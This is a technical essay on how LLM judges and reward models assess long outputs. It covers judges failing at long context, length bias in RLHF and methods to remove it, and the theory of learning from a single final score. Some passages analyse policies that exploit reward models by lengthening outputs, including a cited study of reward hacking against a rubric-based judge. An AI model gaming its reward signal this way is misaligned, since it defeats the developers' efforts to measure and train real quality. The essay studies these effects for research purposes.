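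Tang and colleagues report that accuracy on pairs fell below 50% once the context reached 4,000 tokens, which they call no better than random choice. Gemma-2-27B scored 44.0% at 4,000 tokens, 13.6% at 8,000, and 0% at 16,000 and above. In a preliminary test with 150 pairs at each length, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% at 128,000 tokens.

When a judge gets all 150 pairs wrong, the remaining explanation is that it gave no verdicts the scoring program could read. A judge that guessed would get about half the pairs right, and its chance of missing all 150 is 1 in 2^150, or about 1 in 10^45. A judge could get every pair wrong on purpose only if it knew the right answers. Tang and colleagues find that judges often ignored the required format when the input was long, and they blame "severe format misalignment" for scores below chance. Gemma 2 can also read only about 8,000 tokens at once, which is roughly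 where its score collapses.

If a judge gives a readable verdict in a share v of cases and is right in a share a of those, its measured accuracy is v × a. A score of 27% could come from a judge that gives a readable verdict half the time and is right in 54% of those cases. The score alone doesn't distinguish missing verdicts from wrong ones. The difference matters in training because a program can detect a missing verdict and ask again, while a wrong verdict goes straight into the reward.

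The number of answers can cause the same failure without any change in length. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B was trained to compare two answers and return a choice. It was right on more than half the pairs in most of Tang and colleagues' tasks, but it scored almost zero when it had to rank two, three or four answers. In Long-form RewardBench, 69% of its attempts to pick the best of four answers were invalid.

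Some judges got worse with longer inputs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 57.9% at 4,000 tokens to 80.9% at 128,000, probably in part because the tasks changed. About a quarter of the benchmark's 4,000-token items concern safety, where Gemini was right only 37.9% of the time, and none of the 128,000-token items do. The labels also came from automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference summary. The benchmark is good evidence that some judges fail on long inputs, but it doesn't show how well a judge that still works would assess a long output.

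### Counting claims

A calculation with invented numbers helps explain why accuracy falls with length in some tests and not in others. Following *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), we describe a judge by the probability h that it flags a false claim and the probability f that it flags a sound one. Suppose h = 0.8 and f = 0.05. The judge reads two texts of n claims each, one entirely sound and the other with d false claims, and prefers the text with fewer flags.

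On average, the worse text gets (h − f)d more flags. The actual difference varies around this average, because the judge misses some errors and raises false alarms in both texts. If it judges every claim independently, the probability that it prefers the better text is approximately

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{(h-f)\,d}{\sqrt{d\,h(1-h) + (2n-d)\,f(1-f)}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z.

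| Claims in each text | The worse text has one error | The worse text has one error per ten claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 77% |
| 100 | 60% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | Over 99.9% |

With one error in 1,000 claims, the judge raises about 50 false alarms in each text. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of almost 10, and the real error adds only 0.75 to it on average. If the number of errors grows with the length of the text, the difference between the texts grows faster than the random variation, and the judge becomes more accurate. To keep accuracy near 77%, the worse text would need about three errors in 100 claims or ten in 1,000.

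The formula uses a normal approximation, which is crude for short texts, but an exact calculation for ten claims, with ties split evenly, gives 76%. It matters more that the formula assumes every error counts equally and the two rates stay the same at any length and in any part of the text. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) offers a little evidence for stable rates. In its test, an LLM judge checking single facts was right 92% of the time for short answers and 94% for long ones, though the long answers contained only about five facts each. The rates in the example give a similar figure, 93.5%, if one claim in ten is false. A judge that grades the text as a whole may also notice far fewer errors. With the hit rate that Son and colleagues found for single answers, 9 in 54, and the example's false-alarm rate, accuracy at ten claims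 would be 55%.

The planted-error test resembles the column with one error, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell with length, as in that column. The classifier's did not, possibly because the two texts in each pair were identical apart from one passage. A judge that treats identical sentences identically raises the same false alarms in both texts, so they cancel out. In the example, its accuracy would then be 87.5% at every length. If false alarms cancel out for GPT-4o too, its decline must have another cause, such as a lower chance of detecting an error in the middle of a long text.

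The LongJudgeBench results make sense if quality gaps differ between datasets. Accuracy should rise with length when one writer makes more errors per page than another, because a longer text gives the judge more evidence, but it should fall when the longest pairs come from systems of similar quality, as in the surveys. The example leaves out mistakes that affect many claims at once. If a judge has misunderstood the question, for instance, more claims don't help it. In another LongJudgeBench case, Qwen3-Max confused two streaming technologies and gave a 14,000-token report on the wrong one a score of 8.85, against a human score of 5.37.

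In reinforcement learning, the outputs being compared usually come from the same policy. If each claim in a long output independently has a 10% chance of being false, two outputs will differ in their number of errors by chance. This difference grows with the square root of length, and so does the random variation in the number of claims the judge flags. The judge picks the output with fewer errors about 74% of the time, regardless of length. If the policy improves until only 1% of claims are false, the judge's accuracy drops to about 60%, because most of the claims it flags are then true.

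## Preferring length and misjudging long texts are different faults

A judge that gives a long, poor report a high score may have a length bias, or it may have missed the errors. Length bias always favors the longer text, whereas a judge that is less accurate on long texts makes bigger mistakes on them but underrates them as often as it overrates them.

### Two faulty judges

Suppose a text has true quality q and a length of L tokens. A length-biased judge gives it the score q + L/1,000, a bonus of one point per thousand tokens, and makes no other mistakes. An inaccurate judge adds no bonus, but its score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of L/2,000 points. If two texts differ in quality by one point, the judges prefer the better one this often:

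| Pair of texts | Length-biased judge | Inaccurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both have 500 tokens | 100% | 99.8% |
| Both have 8,000 tokens | 100% | 57% |
| The better has 2,000, the worse 500 | 100% | 83% |
| The better has 500, the worse 2,000 | 0% | 83% |

Researchers can distinguish length bias from inaccuracy by measuring a judge's accuracy separately on pairs where the better text is longer and pairs where it is shorter. Length bias raises accuracy on the first group and lowers it on the second, while inaccuracy lowers it on both. If a length-biased judge adds a bonus of L/1,000 to the score of a text of length L, subtracting that amount corrects the bias completely, but it does not help an inaccurate judge. Averaging several readings helps an inaccurate judge if its errors are independent, but it does not remove a length bonus.

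Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use a more direct test. They rewrite a response to change its length but not its content, then check whether the reward model's preference reverses. If it reverses in more than half of the rewritten comparisons, they call the original preference biased. But when the reward model prefers the worse of two equally long responses, their rules also count that as length bias. This mixes up the two faults, because length can't explain the preference.

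### From a slight preference to longer outputs

RLHF made outputs longer from the start, and researchers mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to open questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and machine-made preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). They then compared rewards before and after training for outputs in the same 20-token length band. Only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, and the rest came from longer outputs.

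The 2% figure is unreliable because average length on WebGPT rose from 100 to 230 tokens during training, leaving few outputs from before and after in the same length band. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the shares were 15%, 19% and 57%.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on how close an output's length was to a target. The resulting policies beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 64% on RLCD and 59% on Stack. Policies trained with real reward models won 58%, 63% and 58%. The judges were language models, which may favor length themselves, but that doesn't fully explain these wins. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight outputs from the starting model gave longer texts than training on length did, yet these won only 48% and 52% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that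 the KL penalty, which discourages repetitive text, led the policy to add detail instead of padding. The models were small and wrote fewer than 260 tokens on average, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

The preference data favored longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer matched 56% of the labels on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet across outputs for the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. The reward models had learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer.

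Optimization would lengthen outputs even if the reward model exactly reproduced people's slight preference for length. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time when it has 100 extra tokens. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a bonus of ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24 points. If a policy starts out equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the longer one by e^(0.24/0.1), or about 11, and writes it 92% of the time. If the bonus keeps growing at this rate, the next 100 tokens would multiply the odds by 11 again, and an answer with 1,000 extra tokens would gain 2.4 points, enough to outweigh a large difference in quality.

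Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Their subject is models that agree with users too readily, but the proof covers any bounded property of an output, including length if developers cap it. When optimization is weak, the change in average length is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[L] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[L] \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(L, r)$$

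If output lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the correlation between them is 0.3, their covariance is 30. With β = 1, outputs then grow by about 30 tokens. As training continues, the policy samples longer outputs, and if the longest of these still score higher, length keeps rising until the KL penalty or the cap stops it. The covariance is also positive when longer outputs are better, so growth in length does not prove that the reward model is biased.

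Recent reward models vary in how closely their scores track length. For *PIKA* (2025), a synthetic training dataset, researchers scored five answers of about 1,300 tokens to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation between score and length was 0.31, and the longest answer scored highest 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, found a correlation of 0.53 in a reward model trained on data where chosen answers were shorter on average than rejected ones. Balancing average lengths in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model won't favor longer answers.

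### Taking length out of the score

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per token, which developers also do to keep reasoning models brief. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, instead build the correction into the reward model. Two small output layers, or heads, read the same internal state, and the model learns to predict human choices from the sum of their scores. An extra loss pushes the length head's score to correlate with length and the quality head's score not to:

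$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of training examples. Another loss keeps the two heads' weights from overlapping. The length head captures the part of the choices that length can explain. Developers discard this head before reinforcement learning, so the policy trains on r_Q alone.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, object that length bias need not be linear. They train a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose steadily up to 100 tokens, flattened between 100 and 200, and showed no clear trend beyond that. They then train the reward model to predict human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions, and refit the network as the scores change.

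Both works report accuracy separately for pairs with a longer chosen answer and pairs with a longer rejected one. From these figures we can calculate roughly how often each reward model prefers the longer answer:

| Test and reward model | Accuracy, chosen longer | Accuracy, rejected longer | Prefers the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ODIN*'s test, uncorrected | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| *ODIN*'s test, two heads | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |
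| Zhao and colleagues' test, uncorrected | 80.1% | 58.7% | 64% |
| Zhao and colleagues' test, two heads | 78.7% | 60.0% | 63% |
| Zhao and colleagues' test, fitted curve | 71.2% | 67.4% | 55% |

In *ODIN*'s test, human raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. The two-headed model still scored the longer answer higher in about 73%, even though the correlation between its scores and length had fallen to −0.03. A model can score longer answers to the same prompt higher even when its scores don't correlate with length across many prompts, and reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt.

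Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar problem with *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), which fits a curve to finished scores and subtracts it. On one set of prompts, this correction cut the average size of the correlation between score and length across prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models then favored shorter answers, and for three of those four the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

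### When length is a merit

A thorough explanation usually needs more words than a vague one, so a correction that removes all correlation between score and length also removes some credit for real quality. Suppose a judge's score is q + 0.001L, where q is real quality and L is length in tokens, and q rises by an average of 0.002 points with each extra token. A line fitted to the scores then has a slope of 0.003. Subtracting 0.003L makes the correlation zero, but it also biases the score against length, because a text now loses 0.002 points for every token that adds nothing to its quality.

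In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) therefore make the weight given to length depend on the prompt. Their reward model, ALBM, scores a response as r_Q + w(x)·r_L, where r_Q comes from a quality head, r_L from a length head, and w(x) from a third head that takes only the prompt as input. The weight can be large for a request for a full explanation and close to zero for a simple factual question. On WebGPT, accuracy was 62.2% for an uncorrected reward model, 57.9% for *ODIN*'s two-head model and 63.2% for ALBM. *ODIN*'s own test had shown a drop of less than a point, so the accuracy lost by removing length depends heavily on the data.

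Bu and colleagues then trained policies on these rewards. The average answer length rose from 198 tokens to 261 with the uncorrected reward model and to 228 with ALBM. According to GPT-4o, the ALBM policy's answers were better than the uncorrected policy's in 37% of cases and worse in 28%.

The advantage looks smaller in Li and colleagues' comparison, which averaged scores on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills after PPO. Policies scored 63.3% with an uncorrected reward model, 61.4% with a fixed penalty per token and 63.9% with ALBM. They scored 66.2% with Li and colleagues' own method, which makes it hard for a small classifier to tell from the reward model's internal state which answer is longer. This method lowered the correlation with length only from 0.53 to 0.47, so that correlation is a poor guide to how useful a correction is.

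Some newer reward models appear to overcorrect for length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school math problems with a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length and a wordy version of the correct one. An older model was much more accurate when the correct solution was wordy. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to avoid length bias, were less accurate. This drop alone doesn't show whether the newer models are biased against length or can't follow long solutions, because either fault would make them miss more correct ones. Testing a wordy wrong solution would have separated the explanations, since a bias against length would make it easier to reject. A correction that Fein and colleagues tried suggests that bias is the more likely explanation. When they removed the component of the internal state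 that distinguishes wordy from short correct solutions, the accuracy gap between the two narrowed without a loss of accuracy on the short ones.

Penalizing length can also damage other qualities. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and increasing per-token penalties. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, training left accuracy and confidence unchanged. Expressions of doubt make answers longer, and reward models tend to score them lower anyway. Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers can miss such effects.

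### When a judge has both faults

Suppose the inaccurate judge also adds the length-biased judge's bonus. When all outputs have 500 tokens, it correctly ranks two that differ by one point 99.8% of the time. The bonus pushes the policy to write more, and at 2,000 tokens the judge ranks such a pair correctly only 76% of the time. The bonus stays exact, so as outputs grow, the policy's signal about quality gets worse while its signal about length stays just as clear. Real judges won't all behave like this, since accuracy fell with length in only some tests. Where it does fall, removing the bias keeps outputs from growing needlessly to lengths at which the judge is unreliable, but it doesn't help with tasks that need 8,000 tokens.

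Inaccuracy can lengthen outputs even without a bonus for length. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write 500 or 2,000 tokens, all its outputs are equally good, and the inaccurate judge always gives the same text the same wrong score, as a classifier does. Average scores are equal at both lengths, so the covariance between length and score is zero. But the scores of long texts are more spread out, so long texts get more of the very high and very low scores. Because the best policy multiplies each probability by e^(r/β), the high scores raise the probability of writing a long text more than the low scores reduce it. If the errors are normally distributed, the best policy writes 2,000 tokens 62% of the time with β = 1 and 87% with β = 0.5. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about agreement with users, where a few outputs with extreme scores can reverse the effect that the averages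 predict. A real policy can exploit such errors only if they follow a pattern it can learn.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that average output length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training with a judge that scored outputs against a rubric. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, while length had almost no relation to meeting the criteria that required something to be absent. This is a correlation, and some of the added material may have been useful. But each added claim could be false, and by the end of training the judge had nearly three times as much text to check.

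## What a single final score can teach about a long output

Even a judge that makes no mistakes and has no length bias returns only one number for a 10,000-token report, and that number doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it. How much this slows learning depends on the length of the output, how its parts combine into a score, and how good the policy already is.

### Noise from the other choices

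Imagine that a policy produces an output by making T separate yes-or-no choices, each with its own parameter, and starts out equally likely to pick either option. The reward is the number of yeses, so yes is always right. The baseline is the average reward, T/2. Let b_t be 1 if choice t is a yes and 0 if it is a no. The policy gradient then gives choice t the update

$$g_t = \left(R - \tfrac{T}{2}\right)\left(b_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \left(b_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\sum_{j \neq t}\left(b_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

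The 1/4 is the effect of choice t itself and always pushes toward yes. The sum comes from the other T − 1 choices. If most of them happened to be no, the reward is below average, and the update makes a correct yes at choice t less likely.

These disturbances average to zero, so the mean update is 1/4, but they give the update from a single output a variance of (T − 1)/16. Averaging over n outputs divides the variance by n. The standard deviation of the average therefore falls to 1/4, the size of the mean update, when n = T − 1. That is 99 outputs for 100 choices and 9,999 for 10,000. If each choice had its own reward and the update used only that reward, the variance would be zero and one output would be enough.

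A noisy judge makes this worse. If the judge adds a random error with variance s² to the total, the variance of the update rises by s²/4, and the number of outputs needed becomes T − 1 + 4s². With 100 choices, the true totals have a standard deviation of 5. A judge whose errors had the same standard deviation would only about double the number of outputs needed, from 99 to 199. This assumes that the errors, unlike a length bias, are unrelated to the output's content.

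### What a baseline removes

Without a baseline, nearly every reward in this example would be a large positive number, and each update would mostly reinforce whatever the policy happened to choose. The mean update would still be 1/4, but 100 choices would take 10,099 outputs instead of 99. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update because the baseline multiplies b_t − 1/2, which averages zero. The average update also stays the same for any other policy, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the choice it is used for.

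In practice, developers have to estimate the baseline. GRPO uses the group's average score, which includes the output's own score. Ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/N for a group of N outputs. With four outputs, the average update is a quarter shorter but points in the same direction. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a related algorithm that Zhang describes, avoids this shortening by averaging only the other outputs' scores.

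A baseline can also depend on everything the policy wrote before the choice, as PPO's value function does. If the value function always predicted the correct average of the final reward, its prediction would change by exactly b_t − 1/2 at choice t. An update based on this change would contain no noise, even though the only reward came at the end. But the value function must learn from the same final scores. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) cites evidence that value networks trained this way often predict nearly the same value at all early steps.

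### Length alone sets no law

Now let the reward depend only on the first choice, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The update for that choice is always 1/4, whether 10 or 10,000 other choices follow. The updates for the other choices are pure noise, which is harmless here because those choices don't affect the reward and have their own parameters. A real model uses the same parameters for every token, so such noise could change other behavior.

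Shared parameters can also make learning much faster. If a single parameter controls all T choices, the mean update is T/4 and its variance is T(T − 1)/8, so signal equals noise after just under two outputs, whatever their length. A final score can therefore teach a habit that comes up throughout a text, such as checking each calculation, much faster than it can teach a decision that comes up once. This probably helps explain why GRPO works on outputs of many thousands of tokens.

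The number of outputs needed also depends on how the choices combine into a score and how often the policy already gets them right. The next table gives the number at which signal equals noise for a single choice, when there are 100 choices and each has its own parameter. The columns differ in how often the policy makes each choice correctly, and the baseline is always the average reward.

| What the score measures | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
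|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether this one choice is right | No noise | 7 | 17 | 97 |
| How many of the 100 choices are right | 99 | 106 | 116 | 196 |
| Whether all 100 choices are right | 10³⁰ | 38,000 | 185 | 99 |

The numbers in the top row rise because errors become rare. A policy that makes each choice correctly 99% of the time gets a given choice wrong about once in a hundred outputs, and even perfect feedback on that choice can't correct an error that hasn't occurred. A pass-or-fail verdict on the whole output is useless for a policy that guesses, but for this policy, which gets 37% of outputs entirely right, it is almost as informative as a separate reward for the choice.

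Zhang's survey also cautions that there is no universal multiplier for length, because the variance depends on the baseline, the distribution of outputs and the correlation between updates for different actions. Yet elsewhere it estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than in a single turn. If this means that 100 times as many samples are needed, the estimate fits the case of 100 guesses with a reward that counts the correct ones. In other cases it can be far too high or far too low.

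### A separate baseline for each token

In the toy case, fair choices all produce gradients of the same size. In a language model, gradients are small for tokens that were almost certain and large for surprising ones. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences to choose a better baseline than the group average.

They start from an older result. If S is the sum of an output's gradient terms, the output contributes (R − B)²‖S‖² to the noise, so the baseline B should be closest to the scores of outputs with large gradients. The best single baseline is

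$$B = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\|S\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|S\|^2\right]}$$

Suppose one output has a score of 1 and a squared gradient of 1, and another has a score of 0 and a squared gradient of 9. Using the average score of 0.5 as the baseline gives a total contribution of 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5, while using the weighted baseline of 0.1 gives 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9.

Li and colleagues calculate a separate baseline for each position t and weight each output by the squared gradients of its tokens up to that point. Measuring every token's gradient would be too expensive, so they approximate its squared size from probabilities that the model has already computed:

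$$\hat{w}_t = 1 - 2\,\pi(y_t) + \sum_{v} \pi(v)^2$$

Here y_t is the chosen token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, choosing the likely one adds 0.02 to the weight, and choosing the unlikely one adds 1.62.

Li and colleagues say the method assigns credit precisely, but it doesn't show which tokens earned the reward. All outputs in a group have the same baseline at a given position. When the only reward comes at the end, a token's advantage varies along the output only because the weights of the outputs in the group change. (If rewards arrived along the way, an algorithm could also ignore those that came before a token, which by Li and colleagues' estimate would halve the noise from rewards on average. A single final reward comes after every token, so there is nothing to ignore.)

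The method is "optimal" only under several approximations. The derivation assumes that gradients at different positions point in roughly the same direction, and that outputs to the same prompt have about equally large gradients still to come. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with the paper's own measurements, in which the ranking of outputs by accumulated gradient size changed repeatedly as the outputs got longer. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the derivation is.

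Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with an automatic check of the final answer, groups of 16 and outputs of up to 8,192 tokens. The table shows each method's best score during training, averaged over 32 attempts per problem:

| Baseline | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average (GRPO) | 25.3 | 31.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
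| Weighted by output length | 27.3 | 35.3 | 84.5 | 93.3 |
| Weighted by total gradient size | 30.1 | 33.1 | 80.6 | 90.8 |
| Separate baseline per token | 30.3 | 37.3 | 85.1 | 93.4 |

The token baseline scored highest on all four tests, but on each one, one of the simpler weightings came within two points. The gap to GRPO was larger when a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, could write and run Python code over up to five turns. On AIME 2025, that model scored 28.1% with the token baseline and 18.5% with GRPO. SimpleTIR, a method that discards invalid outputs, reached 26.7%. Training with the group average eventually collapsed, which the best scores don't show, while training with the token baseline stayed stable.

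The saving in samples matters more for noise. With the token baseline, groups of 4 outputs did about as well as groups of 32, and training used 66% fewer tokens without tools and 68% fewer with them. A baseline estimated from four outputs is slightly biased because it includes each output's own score and weight. Li and colleagues call this bias negligible. Unlike the bias of a plain group average, it could change the direction of an update, because the weight depends on the token the update concerns. But the results with groups of 4 suggest it did little harm.

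Length was also a poor measure of noise in these experiments. The length-weighted method relies on longer outputs having larger gradients, but Li and colleagues found that outputs of the same length differed widely in total gradient size, and that longer outputs in a group could have smaller gradients than shorter ones. When they used length as the weight in their own method, training collapsed early.

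### Does a final score contain enough information?

A better baseline reduces noise, but it can't add information missing from the scores. Suppose an output involves 100 choices, each between two options, and the learner doesn't know which option is right. If a judge marks every choice, one output is enough to learn all the answers. If the judge reports only how many choices were right, each output has one of 101 possible scores and so provides at most 6.7 bits of information. Learning all the answers takes 100 bits, and therefore at least 16 outputs. A simple method, solving 100 equations for 100 unknowns, takes about 100 varied outputs.

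Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, extend this idea to a much more general setting. An output consists of T steps. At each step the policy is in some state s and takes an action a, which earns an unknown reward. The learner has n recorded outputs, each with only its total reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It looks for the reward function r̂ whose sums over the steps best match the recorded totals, and can then use r̂ as if someone had scored every step. Let J(π) be the true average total for a policy π, and Ĵ(π) the average that r̂ predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

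$$\left|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \lesssim T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where |𝓡| is the number of reward functions the learner considers and ≲ leaves out a constant factor. If T doubles, the learner needs at most about eight times as many outputs for the same guarantee, provided that C(π) stays the same. This is what Jia and colleagues mean when they say that outcome supervision (scores for whole outputs) is no harder than process supervision (scores for steps) "up to polynomial factors". A polynomial factor such as T³ can still be expensive, but it grows far more slowly than an exponential one such as 2^T.

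The guarantee is only useful if C(π), the coverage coefficient, is small. It measures how much more often the new policy π takes some action in some state than the policy that produced the data:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{t,\,s,\,a} \frac{P_{\pi}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)}{P_{\text{data}}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)}$$

Suppose the state is only the current step number, the data come from a policy that picks each of two options half the time, and the new policy picks the right option 90% of the time. The coefficient is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for outputs of any length. Earlier analyses depended on the same ratio for complete outputs, which is 1.8^T for T steps, or about 3 × 10²⁵ for 100 steps.

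Coverage of single steps is enough, which is surprising because a reward function can score steps wrongly and still get the totals right if its errors cancel. Suppose r̂ scores one opening too high and another too low, and both openings lead to the same state. The same endings can follow either opening, so no error in scoring an ending can cancel both mistakes, and some totals will be wrong. Jia and colleagues prove the result by applying this argument at every state that appears often enough in the data.

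The same paper also examines how to turn final scores into step rewards when the learner can restart an output from any point and see how it ends. Rewarding each step by its advantage, the change it causes in the expected final score, leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewarding each step by the expected final score itself can favor a worse policy. For example, one output might have an expected score of 0.8 for nine steps and then fail with a score of 0, while another has an expected score of 0.3 for nine steps and then succeeds with a score of 1. Adding up the expected scores gives 7.2 for the failure and 3.7 for the success. If both started with an expected score of 0.5, their advantages add up to −0.5 and +0.5.

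Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how much more data is needed when only totals are available. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, their method finds a policy within ε of the best total from about T⁴C/ε² recorded outputs. They also proved that no method can improve on the T⁴ growth. With a reward for every step, the known lower limit is T³/ε², so using only totals adds a factor of T. On Jia and colleagues' scale, where the whole total lies between 0 and 1, these powers become T² and T. The hard case in the proof has one state per step, two actions and no randomness in what follows an action. This is almost the yes-or-no example, where learning from a final score also took about T times as many samples.

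Learning from a final score also takes more data when the policy gathers its own. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm whose sample count grows with T³, about a factor of T more than a comparable method with step rewards. The count depends on coverability instead of C(π). Coverability is the smallest coverage coefficient that any single dataset could achieve for all policies at once. Their algorithm fits the reward function and the value function together. They show that fitting the reward function first, as RLHF usually does, and then using it to explore can fail completely, because the policy may never collect the data that would expose the reward function's errors.

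### When the number of samples explodes

Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem where learning from only the total reward takes exponentially more attempts than learning from the reward at each step. The reward at each step depends on a hidden direction in a d-dimensional space. An algorithm given both rewards needs about d²/ε² attempts to get within ε of the best policy. Any algorithm given only the total needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d to get reliably within 0.1 of the best policy.

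In this problem, two rewards are each informative alone, but their sum gives almost no information until the policy is already close to the right direction. The number of directions to try grows exponentially with d, so no dataset of reasonable size covers them all. Coverability is therefore very large, so the result is consistent with the researchers' own guarantee. The result concerns the complexity of the reward and does not depend on making the output longer.

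Ren and Xie's exponential result does concern length, but it replaces the sum with a reward of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. They prove that some such problems require about 2^T recorded outputs, even when C is at most 2. The problem is like a combination lock with T dials, each with two positions. Random attempts set each dial correctly half the time, so single steps are very well covered, but a failed attempt rules out only one combination. With 20 steps, their bound requires at least 262,144 attempts to get the expected shortfall in success probability below 1/8. A judge that marked each dial right or wrong would reveal the combination after one attempt.

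Jia and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to the lock, because the reward there isn't a sum. The lock's data come from random attempts, which correspond to the 50% column of the earlier table. But developers usually start reinforcement learning with a model that solves some of the problems, and a pass-or-fail reward can then be quite informative, even on a long task.

Emadi reaches a third exponential result by asking whether final outcomes can reveal that an early step was wrong. Two situations differ only at step t, and everything after that follows the same rules. At each later step, at most a fraction η of the statistical difference between the two situations survives. If Δ² is the difference right after step t, telling the situations apart with a total error rate of at most ε requires

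$$n \geq \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,T-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes when the surviving difference is small. Suppose a partial solution is either on track or off track, and at each step there is a 5% chance that it switches from one to the other. Then η = (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81, and judging a step that lies 20 steps before the end takes about 68 times as many outcomes as judging the last one. Emadi calculates that with η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7 the limit is 32 steps.

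Emadi attributes the difference from Jia and colleagues' result to coverage that gets exponentially worse with length. But the two results also concern different problems, since judging whether an early step was valid is harder than finding a policy with a high final score. If an early mistake hardly changes the outcome, because later steps repair it or other mistakes overwhelm it, a policy that keeps making it loses little reward. The bound matters most when each step should be valid for its own sake, as in a proof. In that case the final score is also inaccurate, since it can be high despite invalid steps.

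According to Emadi, continuing the same partial output many times adds less information than it seems to. If the results of W continuations have a correlation of ρ, they give only as much information as W/(1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 500 continuations count as about five. This limit applies when someone wants to learn about a kind of step across many texts, because continuations of one text share its peculiarities. When someone is estimating the value of one particular partial output, independently sampled continuations are uncorrelated, so each counts in full.

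Emadi's warning about tasks where every step must be right also seems too strong. For a policy that gets each of 100 steps right 95% of the time, the gradient is about 0.6% of what it would be if the reward counted correct steps, and Emadi concludes that the task is nearly unlearnable. But the noise shrinks too, so 185 outputs are enough for the signal to equal the noise, compared with 116 when the reward counts correct steps (see the earlier table). If the policy gets each step right 90% of the time, about 38,000 outputs are needed, so learning depends heavily on the policy's starting accuracy.

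### How well long text fits the assumptions

The coverage condition is the most doubtful one. A language model's state is the whole text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state, and the argument about canceling errors no longer works. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss DPO. At the last token, the state contains the complete output, so coverage of single steps becomes coverage of complete outputs. If a new policy makes every token of an output just 1% more probable, a 1,000-token output becomes about 21,000 times as probable (1.01^1,000), and a 10,000-token output about 10⁴³ times. Their theorem still holds with ratios this large, but it guarantees very little.

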